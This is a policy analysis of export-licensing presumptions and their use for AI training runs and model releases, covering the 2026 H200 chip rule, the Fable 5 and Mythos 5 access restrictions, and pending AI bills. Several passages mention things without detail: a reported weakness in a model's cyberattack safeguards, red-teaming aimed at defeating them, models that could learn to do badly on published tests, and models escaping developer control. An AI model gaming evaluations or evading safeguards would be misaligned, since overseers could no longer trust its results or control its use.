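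The cable rule also has gaps. It contains a separate presumption against applicants with a record of misconduct, such as making false statements about national security in the past 20 years. Such an applicant must establish that it has the required character "despite its past conduct," but the rule does not require clear and convincing evidence or specify what would be enough. A company that had reformed its management could not tell from the rule whether that was sufficient.

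### How the missile presumption loosened

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an export control arrangement that began in 1987 and had 35 member countries by 2021. Members pledge to apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of the most sensitive items, known as Category I, which include complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. They review exports of less sensitive items, known as Category II, case by case. The regime's guidelines allow Category I exports only on rare occasions, and require the exporting government to obtain binding assurances from the recipient's government and to take responsibility for the item's end use. Each member applies the guidelines through its own laws, and no common office reviews applications.

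The range and payload limits were meant to cover vehicles that could deliver nuclear weapons and, from 1993, chemical and biological ones. Large surveillance drones later exceeded the same limits. The United States wanted to exempt the slower ones and in October 2019 gave the other members a proposal based mainly on speed, but they did not reach consensus. In July 2020 President Trump announced that the country would go ahead alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change in January 2021 for the drones it licenses by treating any Category I drone with a top speed below 800 kilometers per hour as Category II.

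The regime's text stayed the same. The Bureau described the change as an exercise of "national discretion" in implementing the strong presumption. It kept that presumption for any slow drone intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction or at risk of diversion to that use. It argued that strict controls were putting American companies at a disadvantage as suppliers outside the regime entered the market, and that partner countries needed drones for purposes such as border control and counterterrorism. It also argued that cruise missiles and other fast vehicles, which would still face the presumption, posed the greater danger.

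Rockets that launch satellites went through a similar change. They share much of their technology with ballistic missiles. Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed ‘Big Barrier’ to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* reports that the Bureau used to deny many exports for launch programs, even to some close allies. In January 2025, guidance from the Biden administration moved these applications to case-by-case review. In March an official told exporters that many applications refused earlier "would easily be approved" and suggested resubmitting them. The official said approval would not be automatic, because reviewers would still check for risks such as diversion to a military program.

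This is unusually good evidence that a review policy affects outcomes, because the official expected different decisions under the new policy for the same kinds of exports, in some cases to the same allies. But it is one official's forecast, not a count of reversed denials.

A presumption that depends on a size limit is likely to face this kind of pressure. As chips become cheaper, more developers will be able to afford a run above any fixed number of FLOP, and some of those runs will be as remote from the original worry as a surveillance drone is from a nuclear missile. Exempting them could be a sensible correction, but it could also lead to further exemptions that leave little of the presumption in place, especially if officials accept the argument about foreign competitors, which AI developers could make in almost the same words. If a treaty on training runs copied the missile regime and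 let each government decide how to implement it, one government could loosen the presumption without the others' agreement.

### What licensing figures can show

The Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the Entity List in 2019 with a presumption of denial. According to documents that Congress released in October 2021, officials approved 113 licenses to supply Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021. These licenses were worth about $61 billion and made up 69% of the requests. In the same period, officials approved more than nine in ten requests to supply SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, granting 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion.

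The presumption of denial did not cover every application, which may help explain why those approval rates are so high. Officials reviewed some items for Huawei case by case if they could support only 4G or older networks. SMIC's entry applied the presumption only to items uniquely needed to make the most advanced chips. Because the totals combine applications under two review policies, they can't be used to calculate how often exporters overcame the presumption. The dollar values are upper limits, since a company may ship less than its license allows, or nothing.

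Applications that officials return without action complicate the rates further. Suppose an office approves 60 applications, denies 10 and returns 30. Its approval rate is 60% if the returned applications are counted and 86% if they aren't. Neither rate shows why the 30 were returned. Some may have needed no license, while others may have been hopeless applications that the applicants chose to drop before a formal denial.

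Delay does not appear in approval rates either. Khalid (2026) argues in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* that the system mainly hurts American companies, citing a survey that the US-China Business Council published of its members in August 2026. Many members reported long waits for licenses to sell in China, and 82% of those companies said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents businesses that want to sell to China, and a survey of complaints can't show how many of the delayed applications deserved approval. But if the wait is so long that the customer buys elsewhere, the application has failed in practice, even though it isn't counted as a denial.

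The rates also leave out exporters who never apply. The Bureau expected its drone rule to bring in 20 more applications a year, partly from companies that the earlier policy had deterred. If 100 companies want licenses but only the 30 with strong cases and 10 others apply, an office that approves just the strong cases will report a 75% approval rate that leaves out 60 companies. In Huawei's case, officials authorized tens of billions of dollars of trade in five months, so the company's listing was far from a ban, but the figures don't show whether the presumption was strict or lax for the applications it covered.

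### A draft for training runs

A presumption of denial is easier to write for training runs than for military chips. An applicant under section 744.17 has already conceded the harmful use. A developer who concedes that a run is large can still argue that it is safe, because size is only a rough sign of danger. A workable text could combine the FCC's precision with the lessons of the missile regime:

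1. The office shall presume against licensing any training run above a stated number of FLOP.
2. An applicant overcomes the presumption by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that the chance of a catastrophe, as the law defines it, is below a stated limit if the applicant takes the precautions in its application.
3. An applicant who cannot show this may instead show, to the same standard, that the run is necessary for an important public aim and that its benefits substantially outweigh its risks.
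4. The burden of persuasion stays with the applicant throughout. If the office denies an application, it must answer the applicant's main evidence in writing.
5. The precautions in a successful application become conditions of the license.
6. If the office misses its deadline, the run may not start, and the applicant may take the case directly to an appeal board.
7. A developer whose run is under way when the law takes effect has 90 days to obtain a license or stop.
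8. The office may exempt a class of runs only after public notice and comment, and must publish its reasons.
9. Each year the office shall publish how many applications it received, approved, denied and returned under each review policy, and how long it took.

The second provision differs from the FCC's test, which requires that a license "would not pose risks" to national security. No developer could prove that about a frontier run, so if the law copied that phrase, developers could get a license only by showing necessity. The limit on risk could still amount to a ban if lawmakers set it so low that no available evidence could show a run meets it. Before passing the law, they should therefore write a sample application that ought to succeed.

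The fourth provision adopts Morgan's view of presumptions rather than Thayer's. Officials must still give reasons, and export law does not guarantee reasons in a form that a court can review.

The seventh provision is harsher than the FCC's approach to companies that already held licenses when its rule took effect. If such a company had foreign-adversary ties by then, the FCC generally sends its later applications to renew or modify the license to the security agencies for review, without applying the presumption about ownership. People depend on the traffic an existing cable carries, while a half-finished training run has no users yet. Stopping the run could still waste much computation, and a developer who expected the law might rush to start before it took effect. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by applying the presumption to every run that begins after they introduce the bill.

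## Case-by-case review, with and without published criteria

Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts, with no stated presumption of approval or denial. The policy therefore doesn't settle whether to approve an application when the evidence is evenly balanced, though published criteria could. In January 2026, the US government adopted case-by-case review with detailed criteria for sales of AI chips to China. Five months later, it restricted access to two finished AI models, then restored it, without publishing any criteria.

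### Who loses a balanced case

In a formal hearing, the applicant would bear the burden of persuasion and so lose a tie, but export licensing has no such default. When the departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee makes the first decision, so two equally balanced applications can end differently if the chair changes between them. Delay works against the applicant, who can't ship anything until officials agree.

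A regulator can narrow this discretion by publishing criteria of different kinds. An entry condition determines whether an application gets case-by-case review at all. For a training run, lawmakers might require every applicant to submit an outside security audit. A factor is something officials must consider, with no fixed weight, such as the developer's safety record. A decision rule ties a finding to a result, such as denying a license whenever two auditors disagree about security. Officials need a decision rule or a burden of persuasion to settle a balanced case, because they could apply any number of entry conditions and factors and still not know what to do.

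### The H200 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip for training and running AI models, to "approved customers" in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. The change applied only if the chips were already on sale in the United States and the exporter shipped them from there to users in China or Macau.

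The milder policy covers only shipments from the United States. Since most Nvidia chips are made abroad, the company has to import them and pay a 25% tariff, announced at the same time as the policy, before it can export them to China under it. Congress has barred the government from charging fees for export license applications, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) suggests that the tariff may be a way around that ban.

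To qualify, the applicant must meet nine requirements:

| Requirement | What the applicant must supply | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Specifications showing total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, US shipments to date, and reasons for any design change | Applicant |
| US supply | Certification, with data, that the exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from chips for US users | Applicant and its chip factories |
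| Volume cap | Evidence that exports to China and Macau are at most 50% of US shipments of the same product, measured by processing performance | Applicant's sales records |
| Barred users | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no barred party will have remote access | Applicant, relying partly on the buyer |
| Customer screening | A description of how the buyer checks its own customers | Buyer |
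| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers from eight countries, including China and Russia | Buyer |
| Cloud services | Verification that the provider will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission, or give barred parties access to them | Buyer |
| Physical security | A description of security at the buyer's site | Buyer |
| Laboratory test | Confirmation that an independent laboratory will review every shipment before export | Laboratory |

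The applicant must submit proof on every point, but the rule requires independent proof only of the chips' technical capabilities, which are the easiest facts to measure. The laboratory that certifies them must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch. The rule accepts the parties' own statements about how the chips will be used. The Bureau promises to confirm "relevant elements" of these other certifications by whatever methods it chooses, but no outsider has to inspect the buyer's data center or test its customer screening.

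The supply requirement is the hardest to prove because it depends on what would have happened without the sale. An exporter knows its own orders, but it must also certify that the Chinese order will not use factory capacity that would otherwise have been used for American customers. The volume cap is much easier to check. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers by the date of its application, total exports to China and Macau could not exceed 500,000.

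All nine are conditions for case-by-case review. An applicant who neither certifies them nor commits to do so before export faces the old presumption of denial. For an applicant who does either, the Bureau and the other departments "determine, on a case-by-case basis, whether to approve or deny." The rule does not list further factors or assign a burden of persuasion. It therefore settles what happens when an applicant offers no evidence, but not what happens when the evidence for and against approval is evenly balanced.

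The Bureau also kept some discretion over who gets case-by-case review. It can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason." That laboratory's clients then return to a presumption of denial until they find another qualified laboratory, even if they had met every published requirement.

The Bureau expected 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't face a presumption of denial. It estimated that these would add a total of 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but hardly enough to prepare nine sets of certifications, several of which depend on a foreign buyer. ArentFox Schiff expected exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply" to receive approvals.

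### What officials approved and what reached China

Export license records are normally confidential, and the results became public mainly because Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released them. On November 19, 2026, he used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records on Nvidia and AMD chips for China, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

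Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved more than 879,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is about 26% of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to sell, but it isn't an approval rate in the usual sense, since officials may still have been reviewing the remaining applications. The period also begins more than a month before the rule took effect, so some approvals may have come under the earlier policy.

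EconoTimes lists nine of the approvals. Seven are for exactly 75,000 chips: Nvidia's for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD's for a ByteDance subsidiary, a Tencent subsidiary, DiDi and Kuaishou. The other two, both for Nvidia chips, cover 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The repeated figure suggests that officials were applying a ceiling to each pair of supplier and buyer. If so, one of the most important terms of these licenses was missing from the published criteria, which cap exports only as a share of US sales.

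A ceiling of 75,000 is also high for AI training. One license could supply enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that regulators have commonly used for extra scrutiny. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so 75,000 of them running at 40% of full speed could complete such a run in about 40 days.

The approvals show that the barred-user requirement also left officials a lot of room for judgment. Alibaba and Tencent both received approval, although the US Department of War has designated them as Chinese military companies. The rule's test is whether a buyer is a "military end user" under the export regulations, which is a separate legal category, so officials did not necessarily break their own criteria. But a reader of the rule could not have predicted that companies with that designation would pass a test meant to exclude military users.

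Few of these chips had reached China by the summer. In February, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The records, dated May 11, mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped." In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

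One reason was that China had its own licensing system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was reviewing imports case by case and approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the chips each company could buy under its US license had to stay outside mainland China. EconoTimes later relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licenses. Counting shipments would therefore make the American policy look far stricter than it was.

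The President had promised sales to approved customers before the Bureau changed its rules, so the new review policy may not explain the approvals. Kessler also pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If that report is right, the head of the agency was favoring approval in a way the published policy did not. Case-by-case review allows this more easily than a presumption does, because officials who are told to favor one outcome can do so without departing from any published instruction.

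### The letter of June 12

The second episode concerned access to existing AI models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners working on cyber defense. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, says Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not say why the restriction was necessary.

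Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreign person in the world was unprecedented.

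Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the Bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

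Neither fits easily. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, while the letter covered users from all countries. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It was also doubtful whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau treated remote use of software as outside its control. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

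The choice of section 744.22 should have mattered for any license application, because the Bureau's text attaches a presumption of denial to every license required under paragraph (b). But Bloomberg, Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review mention no review policy in their accounts of the letter, so Anthropic apparently had to work out for itself how officials would decide. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) does describe detailed filing instructions, including which box in the electronic form Anthropic had to use to mention the letter.

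Read literally, the regulation would have applied a presumption of denial to Anthropic's application. The company might have argued that the presumption was written for sales to hostile intelligence services, and that the letter's other legal ground carried no such policy. The H200 rule avoids this kind of dispute by stating which policy governs when an application falls under more than one. Nobody had to resolve the dispute in Anthropic's case, because the department removed the license requirement instead of deciding an application.

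### Shutdown, partial relief and withdrawal

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The dispute was about a weakness that Amazon researchers had reported in Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the weakness was grave and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

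Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also reported that, before release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyberattack tasks. The company argued that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to such attempts, so a standard requiring recall over one narrow weakness would stop nearly every frontier release.

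Both sides had some evidence, much of it private, and they disagreed about how serious the same finding was. In such a case, the burden of persuasion can decide the outcome. Before June 12, Anthropic could offer the models without anyone's permission. Afterward, it had to persuade officials before restoring access. Lutnick had in effect moved the burden to the company without stating how much evidence it would need.

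Anthropic's staff met with Commerce Department officials on June 15, and the company trained a new automated filter to block the reported technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong."

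If CAISI thought the old safeguards were so strong, the new filter alone doesn't explain why the government changed its position. Anthropic had also promised closer cooperation, including early government access to future models, and the shutdown was disrupting customers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions. A published decision could have separated the technical reasons from the political ones.

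Lutnick first eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. In a June 26 letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he cited "significant progress" and removed the license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. Easing the restrictions on Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials were judging the users as much as the model, because they could vet a short list of organizations that defend critical infrastructure, but not the general public.

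On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter included commitments by Anthropic to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

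Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Legally, however, he had not approved an application, because the June 30 letter stated that a license was "no longer required," as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Other developers can learn from the withdrawal of the requirement only that the government was satisfied on that day. A license would have shown them what evidence was enough under a given review policy, and its conditions would have bound Anthropic under known rules.

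The episode is also a limited guide to licensing training runs. The letters restricted access to finished models, and Anthropic could keep training new ones. Officials had a model to test, a specific weakness to argue about and a repair whose effect they could measure within two weeks. A regulator deciding whether a run may start would have none of these for the new model.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

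Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before its public release, mainly so officials could assess its hacking abilities. The government and the developer could also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

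The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models, so officials could not cite this section as authority to license training runs. But the disclaimer does not forbid the Commerce Department to require a license under another law, which is what Lutnick did ten days later. His letter was at odds with the spirit of the disclaimer but did not clearly violate it.

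OpenAI was the next developer affected. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that officials had asked for a limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. News came twelve days later, on July 8, that the government had cleared a broad launch.

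Officials asked OpenAI for a delay, and the company agreed, although it did not need a license for any of this and the government had not formally denied it anything. It is hard to know how free that choice was, because it came two weeks after the shutdown of Anthropic's models. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. A developer who hears that will probably treat an official request almost as a condition of release.

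The administration was due to complete the framework in August, including a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models." It reportedly did so early that month but did not publish the result. The public knows that a review of releases exists and roughly how long it may last, but not what test a model has to pass or what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

### The critics and the government's answers

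Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps amount to one. It worries that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that this president did so without public rules or clear authority from Congress.

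Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes government approval of AI models in general but considers the June practice worse in some respects than a formal system. He argues that drug regulators have to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under rules that Congress can oversee. In the Anthropic case, outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño overstates his case when he says the process had little or no technical basis, since CAISI tested the safeguards. But officials did not publish CAISI's findings, so his point about outside scrutiny stands.

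Four members of the House, two from each party, had raised this issue with Lutnick in a letter of June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked about the "evidentiary thresholds" behind his decision, whether officials had judged other models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first. They asked separately for the criteria for withdrawing the requirement and for granting a license under it. Granting a license would depend on whether a particular export was acceptable, while withdrawing the requirement would depend on whether the government still needed to review such exports at all.

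Kessler answered some of the criticism at a House hearing in July. S&P Global reports that he denied the letter was based on a phone call from a competitor or partner: "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." He said that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models and that CAISI is responsible for them. He also acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, but said that an "is informed" letter, unlike a license application, does not require their review.

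This makes a license requirement much easier to impose than to satisfy. One department could shut off access in an evening, while an application to restore it would have gone to several departments, which could take up to 90 days, plus any pauses, to decide. The need for speed is a fair reason for the difference if a model is about to enable serious attacks, but a weaker reason for leaving the requirement in place for 18 days without publishing the grounds for it or a standard for lifting it.

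Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. There is some support for this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research group, found that the Bureau had not added anyone to its public Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler told him that more regulation does not mean more national security, though he also expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. Members of Congress have since proposed laws of their own.

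Some secrecy has a reasonable argument behind it. If officials published exactly which hacking tasks make a model too dangerous, attackers would learn what to look for, and developers could train their models to do badly on the test. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, also doubts that any rule can remove the underlying difficulty. He writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly loose controls help adversaries, while overly strict ones cost American companies sales and push foreign customers toward rival technology. Lutnick could not have used a published formula to determine which of those errors was worse in June.

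A government can keep its tests secret and still publish who decides, by what date, and who loses if the evidence is balanced. The notice that export applicants receive before a denial already works partly this way by giving them reasons and a deadline for replying. But it protects only companies that have applied for a license, and Anthropic had lost access to its foreign customers before it could apply.

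## Presumption of approval

Under a presumption of approval, an application succeeds unless the regulator justifies denying it. US export officials apply this policy to many civilian sales, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats new drug trials similarly. In 2026, members of Congress and Anthropic drafted bills that would require no license for an AI model but would let the government stop one. The bills differ mainly in whether officials would first have to convince a judge.

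### How it differs from having no license requirement

Most training runs would go ahead under a presumption of approval, just as they would if the law required no license. But the developer would first have to file an application, describe the run and wait for an answer. Starting early would break the law even if the office would have approved the run. Officials could also attach conditions to their approval, such as a pause for testing, and revoke the license if the developer ignored those conditions.

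Without a license requirement, officials might not hear of a run until it was well under way, and they would need some other legal power to stop it. A duty to notify, the first stage of Belfield's proposal, would give the office a description of the run but no power to refuse it.

### Civilian buyers in China

Section 742.4(b)(7) of the export regulations covers items that the United States controls for national security reasons. As the section stood in November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed every application for Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela for the risk that the items would reach a military user. It had a "general policy of approval" for items that it determined were for civilian users and civilian uses, and a presumption of denial for items that would make a "material contribution" to the weapons systems of the same countries except Nicaragua.

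International Trade Insights, a blog of the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes the general policy as a presumption of approval. The policy dates from October 2020, when it covered China, Russia and Venezuela. Russia now falls under the much stricter policy of denial.

The policy of approval helps exporters less than its label implies, because it applies only after officials have determined that the buyer and the use are civilian, and the section does not assign the burden of persuasion on that point. Suppose a Chinese university with some military contracts orders a laser. If the evidence on the laser's use is evenly balanced, officials cannot make the determination, so the policy of approval does not apply. If the laser would also add little to any weapon, the presumption of denial does not apply either, and officials return to case-by-case review.

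The section lists factors for the review. Several concern the parties to the sale, such as whether officials have refused them a license before, whether they have bought goods unlawfully, and whether they can store the item securely. Others concern the country, such as whether government policies encourage companies to divert civilian goods to the military. A finding about Chinese government policy could count against every Chinese buyer, even those with good records.

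Another paragraph of section 742.4 is closer to a true presumption of approval. It covers the same kinds of goods when they are going to countries outside Country Group D:1, a list of countries that raise national security concerns. Officials approve these applications unless they find "a significant risk" that someone will divert the goods to a listed country.

But officials need only find that a risk exists. If they see a 20% chance that a distributor will resell a machine tool to a listed country, they can call the risk significant and refuse the license, even though the distributor will probably keep its word.

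An exporter also can't rely on a lenient policy if a stricter one covers the same sale, because section 742.4 requires officials to apply the most restrictive policy that fits. A law on training runs would need a similar rule if it had more than one review policy. The law should probably not copy the civilian-use test, because frontier models are general-purpose. The significant-risk test would be easier to adapt.

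### The thirty-day rule for drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Under 21 CFR 312.40, the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, or earlier if the agency agrees. The FDA can prevent this only by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a current one. For a first trial in humans, 21 CFR 312.42 allows a hold if:

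- participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators lack the training and experience to run the trial;
- the brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application lacks the information that the FDA needs to assess the risks; or
- the trial concerns a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women with the disease only because they could have children.

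For later and larger trials, the FDA can also impose a hold if the plan is clearly unable to meet the trial's stated objectives.

The FDA can stop a trial simply because the application doesn't contain enough information to judge how dangerous the drug is, so the company bears a burden of production on risk. Otherwise, a company could file a thin application and argue that the FDA had no proof of danger. Once the application is adequate, the FDA needs another reason to object.

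In a 2016 paper, Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, then at the FDA, studied one year of new applications and found that the agency put about 9% on hold. The problems included poor data on the drug's quality, inadequate toxicology, and weak plans for dosing and monitoring participants. Companies often consult the agency before they file, so the rate would probably be higher without that advice.

The FDA normally tries to resolve a problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless participants face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to reply. Even if the agency doesn't reply, the company can't begin the trial until the FDA lifts the hold, whereas a trial that hasn't been put on hold can go ahead without a response.

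### What the deadline demands of reviewers

Under the drug rule, a reviewer has to find a serious problem within 30 days or let the trial start. The clock keeps running while the company answers questions, whereas in export licensing it pauses. The FDA can work this way because its regulations specify what an application must contain and its staff have reviewed thousands of earlier ones. A new office for training runs would have no such experience.

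The licensing office would also need spare staff. Suppose that twenty applications arrive in a year and each takes five specialists the full 30 days. If the applications arrived evenly, the office would need eight or nine specialists on average. If four companies filed in the same week, it would need twenty. An office with only ten would have to let two runs start without a proper review, or find grounds other than its staff shortage to hold them.

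Longer deadlines would ease this pressure but cost developers more. For example, a developer that rents 75,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $108 million if they sat idle for 30 days. The loss would usually be smaller, since the developer could apply before the chips were ready or use them for other work in the meantime. Legislators could also let the office extend the deadline once if it gives written reasons.

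Thirty days may also be too short to examine a safety problem that can only be settled by experiments. The dispute over Fable 5 took 18 days, even though it centered on one weakness in a finished model. An office reviewing a whole training plan would have more to check, but it could do some of the work before the application arrived by testing the developer's previous model.

### The 2026 bills

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack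 or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia, and no other agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model.

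Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess their precautions. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who would consider an emergency order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, the bill defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

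Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill in September. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

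| | Anthropic draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | A federal judge, on a petition from Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce | The government |
| Required finding | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold, from one of three causes | Imminent catastrophic risk, with similar thresholds | That the model is unsafe, with no published test |
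| What the order could stop | Release or use | Training or deployment | Release |

The Anthropic draft and the FRONTIER Act have nearly the same thresholds for harm, so they differ mainly in who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order based on the government's own assessment, whereas the Anthropic draft would let the model stay available until the department persuaded a judge to stop it.

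None of these bills would require a license to train a model. The blocking powers in the Anthropic and Senate drafts apply to release or use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's emergency order could also suspend or restrict training, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes. But a developer would not need permission to start, so officials could intervene only if they learned of an imminent risk from a verifier or another source.

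### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

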